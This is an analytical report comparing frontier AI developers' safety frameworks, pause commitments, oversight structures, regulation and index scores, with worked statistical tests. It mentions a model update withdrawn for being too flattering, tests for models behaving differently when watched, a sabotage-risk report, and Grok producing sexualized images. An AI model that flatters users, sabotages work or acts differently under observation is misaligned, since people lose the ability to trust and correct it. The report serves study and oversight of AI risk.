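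Manipulation is also the risk that Mensch takes most seriously. Someone who doubts that AI will cause human extinction could still write a good safety framework for AI's influence over people, with thresholds and a rule for withholding a model. Mistral has not written one, and its leader's skepticism about other dangers does not explain why.

### Whether anyone could tell that a threshold had been crossed

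The companies differ widely on how bad an outcome must be before their rules apply. Anthropic's compliance framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, and xAI uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind gives no number. None of the five says what probability of such an event it would accept, although an airline regulator would define a threshold by probability as well as severity.

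In practice, companies compare a model's capabilities with a threshold, and most thresholds are descriptions that leave room for argument. Automated AI research is the best place to compare them because several companies have tried to put a number on it:

- OpenAI's highest level is a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.
- Anthropic's is AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It clarified in April 2026 that this means progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers.
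- Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It now refers only to substantial acceleration over historical rates.
- Meta uses nearly the same phrase as Google DeepMind but explains how it would check. It would look for new benchmarks that models max out within six months of release, repeatedly and in several fields.

A steady tripling of the pace would therefore pass Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's highest one, so the two companies could disagree about whether the same speed-up was alarming.

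Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the most detailed numbers of the five. For cyberattack, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten tries at each. If the model's chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten tries reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and will not deploy it until it has been through harder tests. For a puzzle on which every try has the same independent chance of success p, the threshold is

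1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.75, so p ≈ 0.13.

A model that fails six of seven tries can still trigger the next stage, in which it attacks a realistic corporate network. It counts as high-risk if, for example, it completes one such attack without setting off an alarm. This is a good design because the first test is sensitive and takes few resources, and the more resource-intensive test runs only when needed.

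Meta's standards for safeguards are much looser. In its example, an acceptable model gives safe answers to at least 80% of a set of questions about biological weapons, and to at least 40% when users try a typical range of tricks. For up to 60% of the questions, some trick could therefore get an unsafe answer without the model breaching the standard. Stelling and colleagues, who scored Meta's earlier framework, gave a refusal rate above 99% as an example of a proper threshold. Meta says it may raise its figure for more capable models. Outsiders can at least see the 40% and object to it, whereas Google DeepMind has published no such figure.

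### Who decides and who checks

| Company | Measurable thresholds | Who decides | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly descriptions; a number for automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) | Reviewers of its risk reports |
| OpenAI | Mostly descriptions; a number for automated research | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Tests of security and safeguards; no audit of compliance |
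| Google DeepMind | Descriptions | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | No promised audit |
| Meta | Numbers for cyberattack, refusals and loss of control | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Outside experts where Meta thinks fit; no audit |
| xAI | Numbers for biological and chemical weapons and loss of control | Unclear | Optional outside reviewers |

In every case where the decision-maker is clear, company executives have final approval over launches. OpenAI's leaders can act without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse their decisions. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves deployments and must ensure that the risk team has enough people, money and computing power. That officer is also responsible for Meta's progress in AI, and so has a reason to want the model finished while controlling the budget of the team that might delay it.

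Anthropic has gone furthest in sharing oversight with others. In April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers can criticise the reports, but their criticism doesn't stop a launch.

xAI's numbers are less useful than they look. FLI found that xAI links neither of its numerical thresholds to particular safeguards.

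### What each company says about stopping

The Seoul signatories promised not to build a model whose risks they could not control. FLI's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, though in quite different ways.

Anthropic departed most clearly from its earlier commitment. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes safety goals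 and regular reports on the risks of its models. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

Even the old commitment, in version 2.2, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had built equally dangerous models without them, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Version 3.0 therefore removed a pause that Anthropic could already have avoided under competitive pressure. Anthropic also explained its reasons publicly and at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with revisions that xAI and Google DeepMind made without a clear justification.

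OpenAI loosened its rules a year earlier. It had said that it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, it can release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and Fortune reported that it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI can relax its safeguards in this way only if it admits the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

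These conditions stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they let its standard fall almost to the level of its least careful rival. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic reason the same way, one reckless release could lower the standards at all three. The argument for such clauses is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead and build the dangerous model anyway. This argument is serious, but it assumes that nobody would follow the careful company's example.

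OpenAI still says that it will halt development at the critical level. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI deserves credit for announcing this so quickly, and without a framework it might have had no agreed level to announce. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September. An outsider can't tell from the published rules whether development stopped in between, or which new safeguards made the launch acceptable.

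Google DeepMind's retreat is harder to see because it consists of small changes in wording. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, the company replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also changed "will" to "may" in its commitment to update safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable. The new version adds that the company could consider competitors' models when deciding how much extra risk its own would create. It is now difficult to say who at Google DeepMind would have to stop what, and when, although no single edit abolished a commitment to stop. FLI urges the company to reverse its backsliding on pauses and to say which body can halt a launch against the wishes of executives.

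Meta's change may be the most defensible, although it looks the worst. In version 2, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" as the response to a critical risk, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as the response to a high one. But it also lowered the threshold for its strictest rules. A model once had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now it usually has only to "substantially contribute" to one, so the rules cover more models and apply earlier. Meta also says it will continue developing a critical-risk model only once it has safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which means stopping if no such safeguards exist.

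Meta called the new version more rigorous, which is true of its coverage. It added loss of control, a danger Zuckerberg had called theoretical in 2024, as a full risk category, with tests for whether a model behaves differently when it knows someone is watching. The framework's weakness is how much it leaves to Meta's discretion. Meta aimed to keep risks "within tolerable levels" in version 1.1 and "within acceptable levels" in version 2, but gave no number for either. It also promises to guard the weights of a critical-risk model only as far as is "commercially practicable".

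xAI has less to retreat from. It says that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which commits it to nothing.

The leaders of the top three companies have become more willing to talk about a pause. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. FLI notes that all of these offers depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping together under terms that everyone can verify. Leaders who sincerely fear catastrophe could reasonably prefer a joint pause to pausing alone. But promising to pause only if everyone else does costs a company no money until the others agree, while the promise to pause alone could have.

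### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Frameworks score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning the company doesn't mention it. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each framework on the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

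| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
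| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The scores are low partly because they compare the companies' methods with those that nuclear engineers have had decades to develop. Some companies also had other aims. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out that NVIDIA and Cohere wrote about risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophic risks. G42's third place needs a caveat because SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

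Still, companies could do much better by adopting measures from one another's frameworks. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and got 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best was 75% and the median was 20%. Banks already use boards, auditors and risk officers, so AI companies that lack them have mostly chosen not to copy them. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers, so each of the five could also learn from its rivals.

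In other areas, the companies had little to copy from one another. Nine of the 12 scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, although several of the leaders who warn about catastrophic risk describe this danger more vividly than any other.

The four companies whose leaders are classed as warning about catastrophic risk under both codings have an average framework score of 26%. If an unpublished framework counts as zero, the two companies with skeptical leaders, Meta and Mistral, average about 11%, and those with silent leaders average zero. Coding B adds Zhipu to the warning group, which lowers that group's average to 21%, the same as Meta's score. The frameworks therefore support the hypothesis only weakly, and much of that support comes from counting Mistral's missing framework as zero.

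### Why Meta edges past Google DeepMind

AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues looked only at what each company had committed to in its framework. AI Lab Watch also considered matters such as published research, where FLI lists 40 items for Google DeepMind and nine for Meta.

Meta's written framework had been more explicit than Google DeepMind's. It described step by step how a catastrophe might unfold, and explained how Meta would watch for new dangers after release, while Google DeepMind's used phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Meta scored 75% for describing the outcomes it would not tolerate, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. Google DeepMind was stronger on treating risks, partly because it named the safeguards against misuse it might add once a model crossed a threshold, while Meta listed safeguards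 without tying them to particular levels.

Meta's lead is also small. Its four group scores average 21.25% and Google DeepMind's average 20.5%, a difference that could reverse if one reviewer reconsidered a few criteria. FLI's reviewers, who used SaferAI's indicators for their own grades, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. It seems fair to call the two companies tied on documents, with Google DeepMind clearly ahead on research.

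The scores are already out of date for some companies. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and the first version of Meta's. Meta would probably gain points for its new section on loss of control, its named decision-makers and its protection for staff who report violations. Anthropic would lose points for dropping the pause and might gain some for its outside reviews.

### Does a good document show real investment?

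Writing a framework takes little effort. All 12 together run to a little over 100 pages, and Magic, a small American start-up, wrote one. Having a framework is therefore weak evidence of investment. Failing to write one after promising to, as Mistral and Zhipu did, is more informative, because the effort required is too small to plausibly explain it. More likely, they gave it low priority or did not want to limit their future choices.

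How a company acts when its framework becomes inconvenient is better evidence than the framework itself, as xAI showed in 2025. Its draft framework, published in February, included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds. xAI had also committed to sharing its test results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

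Anthropic's record suggests that people there do use the document. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It would probably not have noticed a three-day delay if it were ignoring the policy. The review also led Anthropic to weaken a rule by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold that required one. It was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that the threshold had been crossed, and did not want to rely on its judgement alone.

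Documents can also understate what a company does. A cautious legal department may change "will" to "may" while the engineers keep testing as before, and Google DeepMind's research record makes this quite plausible in its case. But a company that doesn't build the most capable models can promise almost anything, because it may never have to act on it. The *Second key update* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), an Australian government edition of work by independent experts for the International AI Safety Report, warns that implementation of the frameworks can be mixed.

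Safety promises are most informative about a company's investment when keeping them would slow its research or use computing power it wants for other work. Google DeepMind recommends its strictest protection against theft for models that could automate AI research, and the access controls would slow its own researchers down. Meta promises to give its risk team enough computing power, which would leave fewer chips for training. But Google DeepMind only recommends the protection, and Meta alone judges how much computing power is enough. Outsiders would need an auditor's report to know whether either company had followed through, and neither has promised one.

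## Jurisdiction, business model and size as rival explanations

Illinois will require large AI developers to be audited every year from 2028. If laws like this explain what companies do for safety, their leaders' opinions matter less than the rules they face. A company's business model or size could also explain its place in the ranking. Each of these explanations fits several of the nine companies but fits at least one very badly.

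### What the law requires

A law can raise safety investment by making a company do work it would otherwise skip. It can also lower investment if managers treat the legal minimum as enough. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accuses DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud of something close to this, describing total reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

| Law or code | Main requirements | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
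|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework and risk assessments apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Same thresholds, for models that a company develops, deploys or operates in New York | Starts 1 January 2027 |
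| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Same thresholds | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Transparency and copyright rules for all; risk management and security for the most advanced models | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; the code is voluntary |
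| China's generative-AI rules | Label AI-generated content; remove and report unlawful content; protect user data | Providers of generative-AI services | In force |

Of the three American laws, only California's is already binding; it took effect in January, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm briefing *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Under the full text, available in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must define the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't say where to set them. The company must also follow its own framework, justify any material change within 30 days and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply if it follows the framework and doesn't mislead anyone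 about it.

Because of the computing threshold, all three state laws would also exempt a company that reached the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however dangerous its model was.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Illinois enacted its own AI safety law on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Unlike Illinois, California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

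President Trump has threatened to challenge state AI laws in court, but AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign by June that the White House had done so. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still counted all three laws as enacted.

### Signs that companies respond to the law

Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it is writing a procedure for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 uses the same phrase. Meta's leader is skeptical of catastrophic AI risk, so the law probably explains the procedure better than his beliefs do. OpenAI last revised its whistleblowing policy on 12 January 2026, eleven days after the law took effect. Anthropic's compliance framework uses the same figures as the law, which defines a catastrophic risk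 as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

But companies have also influenced the law. In SB 53, California's legislature declares that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and that it wants to make their reporting consistent. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Leaders who worry about catastrophe may therefore have helped create the rules that now look like a rival explanation for their companies' conduct. Jurisdiction would then be partly a mediator, and treating it purely as a confounder would understate the effect of leaders' views.

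China's rules show how much a specific legal requirement can achieve. They require companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and the government has acted against companies that don't. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits all three Chinese companies with labelling text. Of the other six, only Google labels its text, and it does so voluntarily. FLI bases the Chinese entries mainly on the legal duty, so actual compliance could be patchier.

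Other Chinese rules require companies to remove unlawful content, retrain the model if necessary and notify the authorities, but no binding national rule requires them to assess frontier risks. Zhipu's and Alibaba Cloud's grades fit this pattern quite well, as each got a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment. DeepSeek works under the same rules but got only a D- for current harms, so the law doesn't fully explain the grades.

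### Mistral and xAI, the hard cases for jurisdiction

The EU's code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral as signatories of the whole code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters had reported it would in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta declined to sign. FLI found no public position on the code from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba Cloud.

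Signing the EU code of practice is at least partly in a company's own interest. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that refuses has the same legal duties and must prove that it meets them some other way. Whether a company signed also doesn't reliably predict its rank in the Index. Meta came fourth without signing any of the code, ahead of Mistral, which signed all of it and came last.

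Mistral is the strongest counterexample to the idea that strict laws produce careful companies. Part of the explanation may be that the code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the few most advanced ones, though a company without such a model can still sign it. If Mistral's models fall below that level, European law requires little of it on catastrophic risk, and signing the chapter committed it to little.

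If Mistral's models are above that level, the company has had a legal duty to manage those risks since August 2025 and still hasn't published a framework. It may have given regulators documents that the public can't see, in which case its grade would understate its work. But the AI Act also applies to the American companies that offer their models in Europe, and they have published far more, so European law can't explain why Mistral does worst among the companies subject to it.

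xAI fits almost as badly. The five American developers' scores run from 0.65 for xAI to 2.66 for Anthropic, a gap of 2.01, while the gap between the best and worst of all nine is 2.33. Most of the variation in the Index therefore occurs inside one country. xAI's score also fell from 1.17 to 0.65 between December 2025 and June 2026, the very period in which SB 53 took effect, while Meta's rose.

The penalties may simply be too small to matter to a company of xAI's size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and SpaceX's takeover in February 2026 valued xAI at about $250 billion. A single maximum fine would be

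$1 million ÷ $250 billion = 0.0004%

of the company's value. Managers who don't mind bad publicity could treat that as a minor expense.

The White House's deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring outside safety auditors offers a better test. If jurisdiction matters most, the American companies should all hire auditors at about the same time, and xAI and Meta should be no slower than Anthropic.

### Open and closed models

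A company that doesn't release a model's weights can keep fixing the model after launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can quickly withdraw a model worldwide, and that it did so when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Such controls are worth investing in because they protect every later conversation.

A developer that has released a model's weights gets much less from the same spending, because it can't monitor or recall other people's copies. FLI found no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of the open models it examined.

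An open-weight developer's business model may excuse it from some safety work, but it has more reason than a closed developer to test a model before release, because it can't withdraw the model afterwards. If business model explained the grades, open-weight developers should do badly on monitoring and fairly well on advance testing. But DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral all got an F in Risk Assessment, the domain that covers such tests.

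| Company | Flagship | Weights | Requests appropriately refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 86% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 77% |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | No result |
| xAI | Grok 4.2 | Closed | 77% |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Closed | 86% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 | Open | 94% |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Open | 78% |
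| Mistral | Large 3 | Open | 40% |

The last column gives results from AIR-Bench, a Stanford benchmark of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse. For xAI, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu, the results come from a slightly newer version than the one in the table.

Six of the nine flagships had closed weights when FLI graded them, including Alibaba Cloud's, though the company releases the weights of many other Qwen models. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud therefore differ in this respect despite their nearly equal scores. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have also released weights for weaker or older models, so most developers are choosing which models to release.

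FLI's evidence on Meta is inconsistent. One sheet lists the weights of Meta's frontier model as protected, while another lists them as available for private hosting. The second entry is probably left over from Llama, Meta's earlier family of open models, because The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark was released as a closed model on 8 April.

Zhipu, an open-weight developer, has the best refusal score in the table, at 94%. Releasing weights evidently doesn't stop a company from training a model to refuse, even if users can later undo the training, so Mistral's 40% needs another explanation. A likely one is that its leader, Mensch, says he prefers to let customers add their own controls. He defends this both as a business strategy and as a view about risk, so it is hard to say which it is.

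### What changed when Meta closed its best model

If open weights lower a company's grade, the grade should rise when the company stops releasing them. Meta's score rose from 1.10 in December 2025, when its main models were open, to 1.32 in the summer edition, which graded its closed model, Muse Spark. The other seven companies in both editions all lost points, so easier grading doesn't explain Meta's gain.

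But Meta also published a much fuller safety framework the same month it launched Muse Spark, and reviewers credited the company with more testing. Meta could have published the framework and done more testing with an open model too. Closing the weights may have made it easier to promise to withhold a dangerous model, but Meta may also have closed them for competitive reasons.

Meta has since returned to open models while keeping its flagship, Muse Spark, proprietary. In August 2026 it released a series called Glimmer, which it trained by distillation, meaning that the smaller Glimmer models learned from Muse Spark, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). If Meta's next grade falls while its testing and framework stay much the same, the business-model explanation will look stronger.

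xAI fits this explanation worst. Its flagship is closed, so it can watch users, block requests and withdraw features, yet it failed. In January 2026, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour on X during one 24-hour period, according to figures that the Future of Life Institute collected. xAI first blamed users, then announced limits on 15 January. Investigators found afterwards that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. xAI had the controls that open-weight developers lack and was slow to use them.

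### Who pays for the model

Customers can also push a company towards safety. A bank or hospital that buys access to a model may demand test results, contracts and limits on how the developer uses the customer's data. Consumers with monthly subscriptions rarely have that bargaining power, and users of free services funded by advertising have even less.

The companies' privacy rules fit this pattern. According to FLI, all nine train their models on ordinary users' inputs by default. Four of them give more protection to the customers best able to insist on it. OpenAI, Google and Mistral exempt some business customers, and Anthropic's default applies only to its consumer plans.

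A business customer suffers directly if a developer leaks its records, but it bears only a tiny share of the harm from a pandemic or a cyberattack on someone else's power grid. It therefore has little reason to pay for protection against such catastrophes. Mistral sells mainly to industrial firms and governments, and these customers have not pushed it to publish a safety framework.

Companies with similar sources of income also get different grades. Google and Alibaba both sell cloud computing, but Google DeepMind scores 2.01 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. Google and Meta both get most of their revenue from advertising, but Meta scores 1.32.

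Google and Meta are the most closely matched of the nine developers. Both are huge American companies with closed flagship models, but Hassabis warns of catastrophe while Zuckerberg plays down the risk. Their scores differ by 0.69 in the direction the hypothesis predicts. However, Meta had kept its flagship closed for only two months when FLI stopped collecting evidence, and Google also has a large cloud business. Google got a head start on safety research when it bought DeepMind, which was already an established research laboratory. The comparison also requires treating Hassabis's views, rather than Pichai's, as Google's.

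### Size, means and motive

A large developer can more easily afford safety tests and specialists, and it has more to lose from a scandal. But its managers may also be under more pressure to launch quickly and recover enormous spending on computers. Size could therefore raise or lower the share of resources a company devotes to safety.

None of the Index's 37 indicators measures total staff, revenue or computing power, and the available figures don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic could be valued at $2 trillion in its planned stock-market listing, according to a September 2026 estimate. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in July 2026, and the foundation that controls it held a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of about $250 billion. Google, Meta and Alibaba are among the world's largest technology groups, while Zhipu, DeepSeek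 and Mistral are much smaller.

Computing power would be the most useful measure of size, because developers need it both to build models and to test them. A valuation mostly reflects what investors expect a company to earn later, so a highly valued company can still be short of cash.

Company size fits the two ends of the ranking fairly well, since the four highest-scoring companies are all very large and the two lowest are small. SB 53 also takes size into account. It requires a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and its stated aims include not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. However, it also states that smaller companies' models could pose significant catastrophic risks in future.

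Alibaba Cloud is the clearest exception. It has no safety framework and got an F in Risk Assessment, even though its parent company's revenue is far above California's threshold. The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba Cloud's whistleblowing policy 0.5 out of 10, the same score as Mistral's. A whistleblowing policy is a good test of motive because even a small company can write one.

Alibaba can clearly do technical safety work. Its model scored 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, another Stanford benchmark, the highest of the eight models with results, and FLI's reviewers called its benchmark performance stronger than expected. The company has safety staff in both its Qwen team and its wider security team. It seems to have spent money on the problems that regulators and customers notice and much less on the ones that worry Amodei, which suggests that it lacks the motive rather than the means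 to work on them.

Meta could also afford far more than it spends on safety. It paid $14.3 billion for its stake in the data company Scale AI, according to The Next Web. If everyone on a safety team of 200 earned what OpenAI offered its head of preparedness, their salaries would cost about $110 million a year, and the price of that stake would pay them for

$14.3 billion ÷ $110 million = 130 years.

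Small developers can do only a limited amount of expensive work, such as controlled trials of whether a model helps people make a weapon. But even the large companies ran no such trial on the flagship models that FLI assessed, so these trials can't explain the difference in grades. Many of the practices that separate the companies, such as writing a safety framework, cost little.

Publishing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model, costs almost nothing. Only Anthropic and xAI do it, and it is one of the few ways in which xAI is more open than OpenAI or Google. xAI started because of bad publicity rather than a bigger budget, after unauthorised changes to its prompt caused two public embarrassments in 2025.

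### Legal structure

An ordinary company's directors may feel bound to put shareholders' returns first when safety would cost money. A public benefit corporation has a legal purpose beyond profit, which its directors can cite when they turn business down. That purpose lets them spend on safety but doesn't set an amount, so the spending still depends on who the directors are and who can replace them.

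Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, and each has a special body to oversee it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company. It can choose a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. Shareholders can change the arrangement, but they need a supermajority that gets larger as the trust's power grows.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business whose investors could earn only a limited return. In December 2024, it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, then dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after outside pressure. It completed its restructuring that October, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which is now a public benefit corporation. A committee of the foundation oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI.

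The two arrangements give their overseers different incentives. Anthropic's trustees gain nothing if the company's value rises. The OpenAI Foundation's charitable budget depends heavily on its shares in OpenAI. The foundation may still hold back a profitable model, but doing so could reduce the money it has for medical research.

These two companies have the highest scores, which suggests that legal structure may matter, although part of the link is built into the Index because structure is one of the four indicators in its Governance domain. Google DeepMind came third as part of an ordinary for-profit company, so a fairly good grade doesn't require a special structure. Meta, Mistral and the three Chinese developers are also ordinary for-profit companies, and their scores range from 0.33 to 1.32.

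Structure is also the factor that depends most on leaders' own choices. Anthropic's founders set up a company with a safety mission because they worried about AI, and OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit partly to keep profit from steering their work. If those structures now lead to more safety work, the founders' beliefs had part of their effect through structure, and a comparison that holds structure fixed would miss that part.

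xAI shows that a leader's fear of catastrophe doesn't guarantee such a choice, or make it last. Musk's company became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023, with the purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. It ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later, in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

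## Comparing the explanations in a worked calculation

xAI counts against every explanation at once, because it is a large American company with a closed flagship model and an owner who warns of extinction, and it still failed. Since no explanation fits all nine companies, it helps to measure how well each one fits them overall. The calculations that follow are this report's own arithmetic, based on the overall scores in the Summer 2026 Index.

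### How the calculation works

Coding A, which counts only warnings in a leader's own words, puts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in the warning group. Their average score is

(2.66 + 2.28 + 2.01 + 0.65) ÷ 4 = 1.90,

and the average of the other five is

(1.32 + 0.88 + 0.87 + 0.47 + 0.33) ÷ 5 = 0.77.

The gap is 1.13 points, slightly more than the difference between a B and a C.

With so few companies, a gap that size could be luck. A permutation test checks this by keeping the nine scores fixed and recalculating the gap for each of the 126 ways to give four companies the "warning" label. Only four of these, including the real one, produce a gap of 1.13 or more, so a gap this large would be unusual if the labels were assigned at random. The test suits small groups because it doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

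Labels assigned at random would match or beat the real ones 4 times out of 126, or 3.2% of the time. This is not the probability that leaders' views are irrelevant, and a label that is only correlated with the real cause would do just as well.

### Results for the four groupings

| Comparison | First group's average | Second group's average | Gap | Groupings that do at least as well | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
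| Warning leaders against the rest, Coding A | 1.90 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 4 of 126 | 3.2% |
| Warning leaders against the rest, Coding B | 1.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 7 of 126 | 5.6% |
| US-owned companies against the rest | 1.78 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 3 of 126 | 2.4% |
| Six large companies against Zhipu, DeepSeek and Mistral | 1.63 | 0.56 | 1.07 | 3 of 84 | 3.6% |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded averages. The last row has fewer possible groupings because there are only 84 ways to choose three companies from nine.

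All four comparisons give similar results because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score far above the other companies, so any grouping that keeps them together does well. Under Coding A, the four groupings that reach 1.13 are those three companies plus one of Meta, Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud or xAI. The same test would show an apparent link between safety and almost anything that the top three share and most of the others lack, such as providing mentors for outside safety researchers.

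The difference between 3.2% and 5.6% matters less than it may seem, even though the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance lies between them. Coding B moves Zhipu into the warning group, whose scores then add up to 8.48. Swapping Zhipu for Alibaba Cloud gives 8.47, so the count is seven rather than eight because of a difference of 0.01 points. A single reviewer could shift a score by more than that. When the scores exclude the two belief-related domains, the counts are four for Coding A and eight for Coding B.

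Testing four explanations makes it more likely that at least one will produce a low figure by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% cut-off by four, and none of the comparisons meets the resulting 1.25% cut-off. That correction is too strict here because the four groupings overlap so much, but the problem is common. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found a 34-point gap between the highest and lowest average safety scores. After correcting for multiple comparisons, it could not show that any model was significantly better or worse than the others. It attributes this to the small sample of ten evaluations per model.

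### How much depends on the labels

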